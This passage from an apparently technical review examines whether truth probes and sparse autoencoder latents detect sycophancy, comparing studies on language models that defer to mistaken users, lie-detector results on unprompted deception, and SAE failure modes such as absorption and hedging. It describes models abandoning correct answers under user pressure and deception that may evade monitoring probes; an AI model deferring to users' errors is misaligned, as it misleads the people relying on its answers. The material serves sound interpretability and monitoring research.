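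Karvonen and colleagues still think such tools are worth having. Their test covers mostly simple behaviours with causes that anyone can check, whereas developers use the tools on questions such as whether a model knew it was hiding something, and no other method provides evidence about such internal states. But they concede that most published case studies don't include a comparison with someone who only read the transcript, and they advise treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive.

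Researchers can often test for sycophancy causally by removing the user's opinion, asking again, and seeing whether the answer changes. If a latent suggests a new form of deference, they can confirm it this way and use the results to label examples for a probe. On questions where nobody knows the right answer, the test can still show that the user's opinion changed the reply, but not whether it made the reply worse.

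## Whether truthfulness and sycophancy have separate directions

A probe or sparse autoencoder can distinguish deference to a mistaken user from an honest mistake only if the model's activations differ between the two. If they don't, more labels or latents won't help. If the model represents deference along a separate direction, a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements will miss it, and anyone relying on that probe will mistake deference for honesty. Comparing the tools makes little sense before knowing which case holds.

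The evidence looks contradictory. One study found that truth probes barely detect sycophancy, while another found that, in twelve models, the same attention heads respond to false statements and to mistaken users. Much of the conflict comes from how each study defines sycophancy.

### Truth probes that miss sycophancy

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, published in February 2026, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes on five types of truth:

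| Type | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Paris is the capital of France | Berlin is the capital of France |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Calling a wrong action wrong | Calling a wrong action not wrong |

The sycophancy data came from Llama-3.3-70B's own behaviour. The model first answered multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. It then received each question again with a short biography of the user, such as a physics professor at Stanford, who was confident of a particular answer. In 8.5% of cases, the model switched from its original answer to the user's. Each of these cases was paired with one in which the same user asked the same question but named the model's original answer, and the model repeated it.

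This is a good design because the model agrees with the user in both halves of a pair, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement. The pairs are close to the grid's sycophantic and genuine agreement cells, except that they use the model's first answer in place of the true one. Ying and colleagues got nearly the same results when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly.

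The design also tests the simple account in which a model has one agreement feature $a$ and one correctness feature $t$. Under that account, the difference between the two halves of a pair is

$$(a - t) - (a + t) = -2t,$$

which is pure correctness. A good truth probe should therefore separate them almost perfectly.

Every probe scored an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type of data, and probes trained on any of the five truth types also worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. On sycophancy, however, the truth probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.55, set to flag 5% of honest replies, would flag only about 7% of sycophantic ones.

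A second test makes this failure, a score of 0.55, look more like a missing signal than a reversed one. Ying and colleagues told the model to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance, as one would expect if it had partly learned to flag true statements. The activations still contained information about literal truth, but with the labels reversed, whereas a score of 0.55 reflects hardly any information in either direction.

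The questions may also have been too hard for the truth probes. The model gave in to the user more often when it was less confident of its first answer, and the probes may have only a weak truth signal to detect when the model is uncertain. Requiring the model to give its answer a probability above 0.5 reduces this problem, but the model can still be quite unsure above that threshold. Running the truth probes on the same exam questions with no user opinion would show how much of their failure comes from the questions' difficulty.

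### What a probe trained on everything shows

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, including sycophancy, it performed about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on a single domain fails to find them.

They also looked for such directions by repeatedly training a probe, removing its direction from the activations and training another. The first five directions each worked across all the domains. After removing these and several others that some domains shared, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were near chance elsewhere. They call this mixture of general, partly shared and domain-specific directions a "truthfulness spectrum".

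A successful joint probe doesn't show that the model has a general feature for falsehood. Suppose an ordinary false statement adds 1 along a direction $u$, and a sycophantic answer adds 1 along $v$, at right angles to $u$. A probe along $u$ doesn't detect sycophancy. A probe along $u + v$ rises by 1 in both cases, so it looks general even though the model represents the two separately. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why their general direction worked poorly for steering. They define a truth direction by what a probe can read from it, so $u + v$ qualifies under their definition. Such a direction is also useful for monitoring, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model represents sycophancy as a kind of lying.

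### Comparing directions when most dimensions are idle

The cosine between two probes' weight vectors can be a very misleading test of whether the probes detect the same thing. The activations in this study have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 100 of them. Along the rest, a probe can have large weights that change the cosine but hardly affect the probe's scores.

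Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights each dimension by how much the data vary along it. For probes $w_A$ and $w_B$, with $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the test data,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

The two-dimensional probes $w_A = (1, 10)$ and $w_B = (1, -10)$ have an ordinary cosine of $-99/101 \approx -0.98$, so they seem to be opposites. But if the data have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 0.01 along the second, their Mahalanobis cosine is $(100 - 1)/(100 + 1) \approx 0.98$. The probes rank the examples in almost the same order because they disagree only on the second dimension, which varies very little.

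Across pairs of domains, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred ($R^2 = 0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. On five kinds of simulated data, the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1%.

The 98% figure is less surprising given that the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B ranks those data almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate with B's will rank them well too. The measure also can't predict transfer to an unlabeled domain, because fitting probe B requires labels from that domain. It is useful as a warning that a low ordinary cosine between two fitted probes is weak evidence that a model represents two properties separately. The definitional and empirical probes had an ordinary cosine near zero and still transferred at 0.99. This problem should affect difference-in-means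 directions less, because a dimension that hardly varies adds little to a difference between averages.

### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. Probes trained on four of the truth types, all but ethics, scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. These probes used a stronger penalty on their weights than the ones that scored about 0.55. A smaller Llama showed the same pattern, but two Qwen models showed it only with the stronger penalty.

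They suggest that post-training moves sycophancy away from other kinds of falsehood, and that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The first claim is well supported for Llama, but the second is doubtful, because Llama-3.3-70B was one of the models with poor transfer and gave in to the user in only 8.5% of cases. Pandey's training experiments also suggest that sycophantic behaviour can change a lot without a change in how the sycophancy and truth directions relate. Training Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B against sycophancy cut their sycophancy rates from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%, respectively, while transfer between sycophancy and truth probes changed by less than 0.03.

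### The same heads in twelve models

Pandey (April 2026) concluded the opposite, that a model that defers to a user's error has detected it the same way it detects any false statement, but agrees anyway.

The evidence starts with two kinds of trivia prompt. In one, a user gives the answer they believe is right and asks "Am I correct?" The other is a question about whether a statement is true or false. Each kind has a version with the right answer and one with a wrong answer, and the two kinds use different facts. Pandey calls the contrast between the two true-or-false versions "lying", but nobody lies in these prompts, and the contrast measures the difference between true and false statements.

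Pandey compared the vector each attention head adds to the residual stream for right and wrong answers, and ranked the heads by the length of the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, 21 of the 32 heads that changed most for mistaken users were also among the 32 that changed most for false statements, when about one would be expected by chance. Across twelve models from five labs, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the overlap ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B. Unrelated tasks such as judging sentiment also shared heads with sycophancy, at four to seven times the chance rate, but tasks about correctness typically shared far more. Intervening on the shared heads changed how often several models deferred, while accuracy on factual statements stayed nearly the same where Pandey measured it.

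The heads also write in related directions. In six models, the average cosine between what a leading head writes for mistaken users and what it writes for false statements was between 0.43 and 0.81. Individual heads varied a lot, and in five of the six models at least one of the 20 leading heads had a negative cosine. In the residual stream as a whole, the cosines were 0.44 to 0.73. When Pandey shuffled the labels, the 95th percentile of the cosines was between 0.30 and 0.50, depending on the model. The evidence is therefore much weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, with a cosine of 0.44 against a 95th percentile of 0.38, than for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 0.73 against 0.49.

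Probes trained on the mistaken-user prompts transferred to false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.84 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they reached only 0.61, close to the chat-model results of Ying and colleagues. Qwen2.5-1.5B also has the highest residual-stream cosine of the six models, which is another reason to interpret cosines cautiously.

### Latents that respond to both

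Pandey repeated the comparison using public sparse autoencoders for four models. The table shows how many of the top 100 latents for mistaken users were also among the top 100 for false statements.

| Model | Layer | Shared latents out of 100 | Rank correlation over the whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 24 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 31 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 38 | 0.36 |
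| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | 21 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 41 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50 | 36 | 0.17 |

If latents were drawn at random, fewer than one would be shared, so the overlaps are 34 to 269 times the chance level. This comparison overstates the result because most latents in a dictionary are inactive on any given set of prompts, and the active ones will overlap far more often than random draws.

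In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and false statements shared 41 latents. In a control using film reviews, sycophancy and sentiment shared 24, and false statements and sentiment shared 32. Much of the overlap therefore seems to concern judging statements of any kind, but there is a modest additional overlap for factual error.

The overlap is also smallest among the strongest latents. The two tasks shared only two of their top ten latents, compared with 12 of the top 50 and 229 of the top 500. A researcher who picks the single latent with the largest difference, as Sun and colleagues did for addressivity, would probably get different latents for the two tasks. Supervised probes at the same layer also overlapped only partly. The 41 shared latents accounted for 24% of the sycophancy probe's norm, more than the average of 13.5% in a random comparison, but most of the probe lay outside the shared set.

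### Giving up an answer under doubt

Genadi and colleagues had already compared the two properties under a third kind of pressure, the bare question "are you sure?" They compared probe directions for giving in, taken from Gemma-3-4B's attention heads, with the "truthful" directions from earlier work on factual accuracy.

The average cosine between the sycophancy and truthfulness directions was −0.22, and they shared about a third of their 32 leading heads. A negative cosine is expected because one direction points towards sycophancy and the other towards truth. If sycophancy were just untruth, the cosine would be −1. The magnitude, 0.22, is therefore the figure to compare with Pandey's head cosines of 0.43 to 0.81. Because the directions are fitted probe weights, the ordinary cosine may understate how much they have in common.

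Genadi and colleagues' steering result doesn't depend on cosine similarity. Moving activations along the truthful direction made the model more accurate both before and after the challenge, but it still abandoned correct answers about as often. Steering with the sycophancy direction made it abandon them less often, with little effect on accuracy. They conclude that accuracy and resistance to deference come from "related but distinct mechanisms", which seems fair for this kind of pressure in this model.

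### Shared heads, different directions

Distinguishing heads from directions resolves part of the conflict. Pandey ranks heads by the length of the change in their output. If a head's output changes by $(3, 0)$ for one task and $(0, 3)$ for another, its importance is 3 for both, but the two directions are at right angles, so a probe built for the first task would detect nothing in the second.

Pandey compared agreement with factual errors to agreement on contested opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads were important for both, but the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an absolute cosine below 0.14. Truth probes can therefore fail even when the heads are shared.

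In an appendix, the study reconciles these findings more fully, arguing that probes fitted to the whole residual stream pick up details specific to their own task. The weight vectors of probes for different tasks therefore look almost unrelated (a cosine of about 0.1), while differences between means keep only what the tasks share. On this view, Ying and colleagues missed the common direction because their probes overfitted, and Genadi and colleagues found limited overlap because of differences in prompt format.

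The point about weight vectors is sound and fits the Mahalanobis result, but it is less convincing as an explanation of failed transfer. Truth probes still scored only 0.62 and 0.59 on sycophancy in the chat models with the stronger penalty, which should curb overfitting. The probe that scored 0.83 in Gemma-2-2B was also a logistic regression on the residual stream, according to another appendix of the same study. The claim about format has a similar problem, since Pandey also used different templates for mistaken users and for false statements.

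### What each dataset calls sycophancy

A simpler explanation is that, with Pandey's labels, detecting sycophancy and detecting false statements are almost the same task. Pandey reads the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has replied, and labels a prompt "sycophancy" whenever the user is wrong. Many of those prompts led to a correction. Gemma-2-2B, for instance, agreed with the mistaken user only 28% of the time. The probe therefore detects users' errors, so it is not surprising that it also detects false statements.

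Other datasets also tie sycophancy to truth. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the claims that the assistant confirms come from the same study's truth dataset. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) controls more carefully for agreement. In 29% of its negative examples, the user is right and the reply agrees, so a probe that has learned only agreement would misclassify them. That probe would still score an AUROC of about 0.86 because it ranks the other 71% correctly. Since every negative reply is true and every positive one is false, a probe that detects only whether a reply is false could score 1.

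| Study | Counted as sycophantic | Compared with | Who chose the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* | Model drops its answer for the user's | Model agrees with a user who names its answer | The model |
| Genadi and colleagues | Model drops a correct answer when doubted | Model keeps it | The model |
| Pandey | User states a wrong answer | User states the right answer | No reply yet |
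| *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* | Reply confirms a false claim | Reply confirms a true claim | The researchers |
| Bajwa and Poesio | Reply repeats a false claim | Reply states the truth | The researchers |

In every row, a reliable signal for "this is false" would separate the two groups, at least where the model's first answer was right. The labels alone therefore can't explain why truth probes transfer in some studies and fail in others. The probes seem to transfer well when the model has only read somebody's error, and poorly when the model itself has adopted it.

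Lie detection shows a similar split. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), lie detectors scored 0.90 to 1.00 on deception that a prompt had asked for, and 0.53 to 0.72 on deception that the model produced unprompted. Sycophancy is usually unprompted too. The comparison is loose because these studies also differ in models, topics and difficulty, and nobody has yet varied only the source of the reply.

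### Lying, or changing its answer

A truth probe might also fail to flag the user's answer because the model no longer represents it as false. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that factual sycophancy is mostly an excessive form of revising an answer in light of new information, which is otherwise useful.

Researchers gave four commercial models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, exam questions that the models could answer, along with a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed such claims more often when they came from an apparently reliable source than when they came from the user. They deferred about as much when only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer, even though separate checks showed that they could identify the audience. If deference were an attempt to win the user's approval, it should have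 weakened in that case.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for probes. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.6, D 0.2, and B and C 0.1 each. A professor who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors fall evenly on the other three options, says D. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(D) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.067} \approx 0.75.$$

A reasonable person in this position would switch to D and would not be lying. If the model had started at 0.95 for A and 0.02 for D, it should have kept A, now at about 0.78. Shapira and colleagues don't claim that models follow Bayes' rule. Still, Ying and colleagues observed a similar pattern, in which the users were confident experts and the model gave in mainly where it was unsure. Some of their "sycophantic lies" may therefore be honest changes of answer.

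Chen and colleagues found that the attention heads that retrieve an answer in Llama-3.1-8B strongly encode the correct answer when the user states no opinion, but the user's wrong answer when the user gives one. The opinion seems to change what the model retrieves, so the model may not first retrieve the right answer and then suppress it. When the user only expresses doubt, without suggesting another answer, however, some of the heads involved still encode the original correct answer.

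Pandey has evidence for the other view. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between cases where the model resisted the user and cases where it gave in was widest at layer 19 and then shrank by more than half, which would fit a model that detects an error and then overrides it. But a gap between the two groups doesn't show that the model favoured the right answer when it gave in, and in Llama-3.1-70B the gap was widest at the end of the network. Qwen3-8B agreed with every mistaken user in the test, yet its activations distinguished mistaken users from correct ones well enough for the probe to transfer at 0.85. It is less clear whether the agreement was deference, because Qwen3-8B also scored 50% on neutral true-or-false questions, which is what it would score by always giving the same answer.

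A truth probe could test whether a sycophantic model updates its estimate of what is true or overrides it. If the model updates, the probe's score for the user's answer should rise when the user seems more reliable. If the model overrides its estimate, the score should stay low while the reply changes. Even if the model updates, there is still something to detect, since probes trained on the sycophancy pairs of Ying and colleagues scored above 0.95 on held-out pairs. Those probes may be detecting a conflict between the user's answer and the model's own first choice.

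### What this means for a probe and for a latent

A supervised truth probe is a poor substitute for a sycophancy probe. It may recognize a user's mistake when the model reads it but miss the mistake when the model goes along with it, which is the case a monitor needs to catch. Training the probe on sycophantic replies fixes this for the kinds of deference in the training data, and adding those replies to a general truth dataset seems to reduce accuracy elsewhere only slightly. Ying and colleagues still warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe. The training examples should include replies in which the model gave in to the user without being instructed to.

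A dictionary latent that fires both for mistaken users and for plain false statements may accurately reflect what the model does, though people tend to treat it as a failed sycophancy latent. Suppose the direction for mistaken users is $s + p$ and the one for false statements is $s + q$, where $s$, $p$ and $q$ have equal length and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between the two directions is then 0.5, within the range that Pandey found for individual heads. A faithful dictionary would have one latent for the shared part $s$, which fires in both cases, and separate latents for $p$ and $q$.

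The shared latent can still help to detect sycophancy if it is combined with a second latent that fires when the model agrees with the user. If each latent scores 1 when it fires, the total is 2 when the model agrees with a false claim, and 1 when it agrees with a true claim or corrects a false one. A threshold of 1.5 therefore separates sycophantic agreement from the other two cases. If the shared latent were used alone to detect sycophancy, it would also flag a model that corrects its user.

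## How feature splitting and absorption distort a dictionary

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't reliably produce a faithful dictionary, because the latents that best reduce the training loss don't always match the model's features. A broad latent can split into several narrow ones. In absorption, a broad latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead. Either problem can mislead a researcher about what an "agreement" latent represents.

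### No width gives the right latents

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete, and atomic (no unit has smaller parts). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They used two Gemma Scope dictionaries and eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, all eight for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI.

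Researchers took latents from a wider SAE and inserted them one at a time into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the narrower SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the combined SAE is adding the same information twice, so the latent is a variant of what the narrower SAE already had. The outcome depended largely on the highest cosine similarity between the latent's decoder direction and any in the narrower SAE, and the researchers used 0.7 as the dividing line. By that test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary carried new information, and the other 879 were variants of what the 768-latent dictionary already covered.

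The narrower dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and the wider ones are not atomic. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active. Because SAE training favours fewer active latents, an SAE with room for nine may learn "blue square" and drop "blue".

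Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with E. The parts of a rugby latent included sports, words starting with R, and Ireland.

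The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so it missed much of their content. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's parts and had to pick the latent's description out of five. It succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The parts are clearly meaningful, but the test is fairly easy, because "scientists" alone might be enough to pick out Einstein from four random alternatives. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which is better evidence that latents in a wide SAE are combinations.

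A narrow dictionary lacks some concepts, and a wide one replaces some general concepts with combinations of concepts. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width is right and advise trying several widths for each task. However, they studied only two small models, and none of their dictionaries was as large as the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet.

SAE dictionaries are also not unique. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) matched latents between pairs of SAEs and found that only some had a close counterpart in the other SAE. Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable, so a single training run probably misses concepts that another run would find. A model may therefore represent sycophancy even if the dictionary has no latent for it.

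### Agreement in pieces

A narrow dictionary might have one latent for agreeing with the user. In a wider dictionary, that latent might split by topic into agreement about arithmetic, medicine and politics, or by tone into warm and curt agreement.

Some splits would be useful. Llama-3.1-8B represents deference on facts and deference on opinions along partly different directions, so two latents would describe deference better than one. Chanin and colleagues found a harmless split in a Gemma Scope dictionary, where one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L", so anyone looking for the letter would find both.

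A split by topic is more misleading when a researcher finds only one of the latents. Someone who searches with arithmetic prompts will find the latent for agreement about arithmetic and may label it "agreement". If there are five equally common topics with one latent each, this latent fires on only a fifth of all agreeing replies. As an on-or-off detector with no false alarms, it has an AUROC of 1.0 on the arithmetic prompts but 0.60 across all five topics.

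Splitting a feature by tone can also combine concepts that are useful to keep separate. A latent for warm agreement combines agreement and praise, as "blue square" combines colour and shape, although Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly perpendicular directions for agreement and praise. The training loss doesn't prevent this. As *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term favours descriptions with few active latents, whether or not the model uses the same units.

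### How a latent loses its exceptions

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the broad latent still exists and looks right. An invented example shows how it arises. Suppose every agreeing reply has the direction $a$ in its activation, and agreement with a false claim adds a second direction $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal unit vectors. A genuine agreement then has the activation $a$, and a sycophantic one has $a + b$.

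The obvious dictionary has one latent along $a$ and one along $b$. On a sycophantic reply, both fire with strength 1, for a total of 2. But a single latent along $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ can reconstruct the same activation exactly by firing with strength $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. This gives a lower SAE penalty, whether the penalty counts active latents or adds up their strengths.

For this to work, the agreement latent must stay silent on sycophantic replies. Its encoder can achieve that by reading the direction $a - b$:

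$$(a-b)\cdot a = 1, \qquad (a-b)\cdot(a+b) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

With 1,000 agreeing replies, of which 300 are sycophantic, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| | Latents along $a$ and $b$ | Latents along $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Strengths on each of 700 genuine agreements | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Strengths on each of 300 sycophantic agreements | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Total activation | 1,300 | about 1,124 |
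| Total count of active latents | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Training can also reach the second dictionary by small steps. Let $\delta$ be the share of the agreement direction that the specific latent has taken over, from 0 to 1. On a sycophantic reply, the agreement latent fires with strength $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent with strength $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, so the total is

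$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}.$$

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ grows, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Chanin and colleagues prove the same result for latents of unrestricted length. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves it for latents of length 1, and also covers SAEs that allow a fixed number of active latents, where absorption frees a place for another latent.

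The agreement latent now fires on the 700 genuine agreements and on none of the 300 sycophantic ones. The model in this example has no feature specific to genuine agreement, but a researcher could easily conclude that it does because the latent separates the two groups perfectly. The latent's decoder direction is still $a$, which all agreement shares, so steering with it would promote both kinds of agreement. This example illustrates the mechanism and is not evidence that any real dictionary contains such a latent.

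It also relies on $b$ never occurring without $a$. Chanin and colleagues varied this condition in small SAEs trained on artificial data. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE showed full absorption. In an intermediate case, where the specific feature appeared alone 5% of the time, the general latent still fired when both features were present, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1.00. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 would miss every such case.

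### The letter S, except for "short"

To test whether absorption happens in real language models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, because its label is indisputable. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples of words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a logistic-regression probe and compared it with the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's.

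They scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that start with the letter) and recall (the share of words starting with the letter that are flagged). They tested all the Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and none matched the probe. Latents in the sparsest dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, as expected from absorption, while those in less sparse dictionaries tended to have low precision and high recall.

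In one example from a layer-3 dictionary, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the S probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires on variants of "short" instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the S direction to the residual stream as latent 6510 does.

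The researchers then switched off latents one at a time. For "short", switching off latent 1085 lowered the model's raw output score for the letter S, relative to the average wrong letter, by more than 6 points. No other latent had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. Latent 1085 therefore carried the information about the first letter as well as the word itself.

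Their absorption rate counts such cases automatically:

1. They find the main latents for a letter. A further latent counts as one of them if adding it to a $k$-sparse probe raises F1 by more than 0.03, which allows for ordinary splitting.
2. They collect the words that the logistic-regression probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. For each word, they estimate the effect of switching off each active latent. They count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.
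4. They divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

In the agreement example, this rate would be 0.3. All the real SAEs showed some absorption, including ones the team trained on Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The rate rose with the dictionary's width and sparsity and had no obvious pattern across layers. Changing width or sparsity reduced the problem but did not remove it.

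These rates are probably too low, because the measure leaves out words for which the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where attention heads have already moved the first-letter information to a later token, so switching off latents at the word itself has no effect. That would be a problem for studying sycophancy, because in the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues studied, sycophantic and genuine agreement separate only in the middle and later layers.

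Reading the texts that activate a latent most strongly won't reveal absorption. For latent 6510, those texts would all contain words starting with S. To discover that the latent doesn't activate on "short", someone has to collect words starting with S without using the latent, then check which ones fail to activate it.

### Better descriptions, worse gaps

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, extended the measurement to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Instead of switching latents off, they measure how much of the letter's probe direction each latent supplies. If the main latents supply $M$ and other latents supply $A$, the score for a word with absorption is

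$$\frac{A}{A + M}.$$

If the main latent contributes one unit and other latents contribute three, the score is 0.75. This measure works at every layer and includes partial absorption, but it is much more permissive than the original. In the published settings, any other latent that contributes even slightly in the letter's direction can count as absorbing, so the score may include accidental overlap between unrelated latents. Its values aren't directly comparable with the original rates.

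Absorption still got worse as the dictionary grew in six of the seven designs. But the wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and a language model could describe their latents more accurately. A researcher who picks the dictionary with the best descriptions may therefore pick one with more absorption.

Allowing more active latents reduces absorption, but people find the latents of sparser dictionaries easier to interpret. *SAEBench* recommends an average of 50 to 150 active latents per token as a compromise.

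A strong sparsity penalty can also erase the difference between related concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this outcome, in which a general concept and its special cases collapse into one shared direction. Suppose $k$ special cases are active at once, each consisting of the shared direction plus a distinct part of size $\alpha$. Representing them separately costs $k$ active latents at a price of $\lambda$ each. Using the shared direction alone costs one latent, but leaves an error of $\alpha^2$ per case. The shared direction is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

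$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

This formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested on artificial data. If forms of agreement differ only slightly inside a model, $\alpha$ is small and even a mild penalty could merge them. With three forms active and $\alpha = 0.3$, the limit is 0.135.

### Nested dictionaries and hedging

The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) train one dictionary of 65,536 latents to reconstruct each activation five times, using only its first 2,048 latents, then its first 6,144, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the five errors.

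In the agreement example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the agreement latent but not the sycophantic one. If the agreement latent does not fire on a sycophantic reply, the smallest dictionary leaves all of $a + b$ unexplained, a squared error of 2. If it fires with strength 1, only $b$ remains, and the error is 1. The nested loss therefore penalises this failure to fire, which the ordinary loss rewards.

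Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of tokens. Both were SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active latents:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka training made reconstruction slightly worse and took about 50% longer. The improvement also appeared outside spelling. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent dictionary had a latent for female words that fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an ordinary 1,000-latent dictionary, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A 25,000-latent Matryoshka dictionary had latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and its general female-words latent still fired on both.

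*SAEBench* also found that Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption, which increased only slightly with width. With more than 200 active latents on average, however, they often performed no better than other designs on its tests.

The nested design has a less visible drawback called hedging, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) identified in SAEs with too few latents. When an SAE has only one latent for two correlated features, it can reduce reconstruction error by pointing the latent partly towards both. The reconstruction term causes hedging, so in cases like the agreement example a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it.

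If one latent has to reconstruct all 1,000 agreeing replies as accurately as possible, its best direction is about $0.94a + 0.35b$ instead of $a$. It then fires with strength 0.94 on genuine agreement and 1.29 on sycophantic agreement, so a researcher might mistake it for a weak sycophancy detector. Features that tend to exclude each other also cause hedging, but with the opposite sign. If praise rarely accompanies correction, a praise latent could contain a negative amount of the correction direction.

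*Feature Hedging* measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing the training, and checking whether the old latents lost some of the new latents' directions. Hedging was worst in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536. In one example, when a new latent for web page style sheets appeared, an old latent for a type of link that often points to style sheets lost part of its direction.

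Narrowing a dictionary to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse. A Matryoshka SAE has the same problem, because its smallest nested dictionary is a narrow SAE. Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from the general latent's encoder, while hedging adds some. One proposed fix gives the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss to try to make the two effects cancel. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each nested dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one beat both an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on several tests, and absorption stayed low. But the right balance differs between latents, so a single set of weights can't remove both faults from every latent.

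### Keeping directions apart

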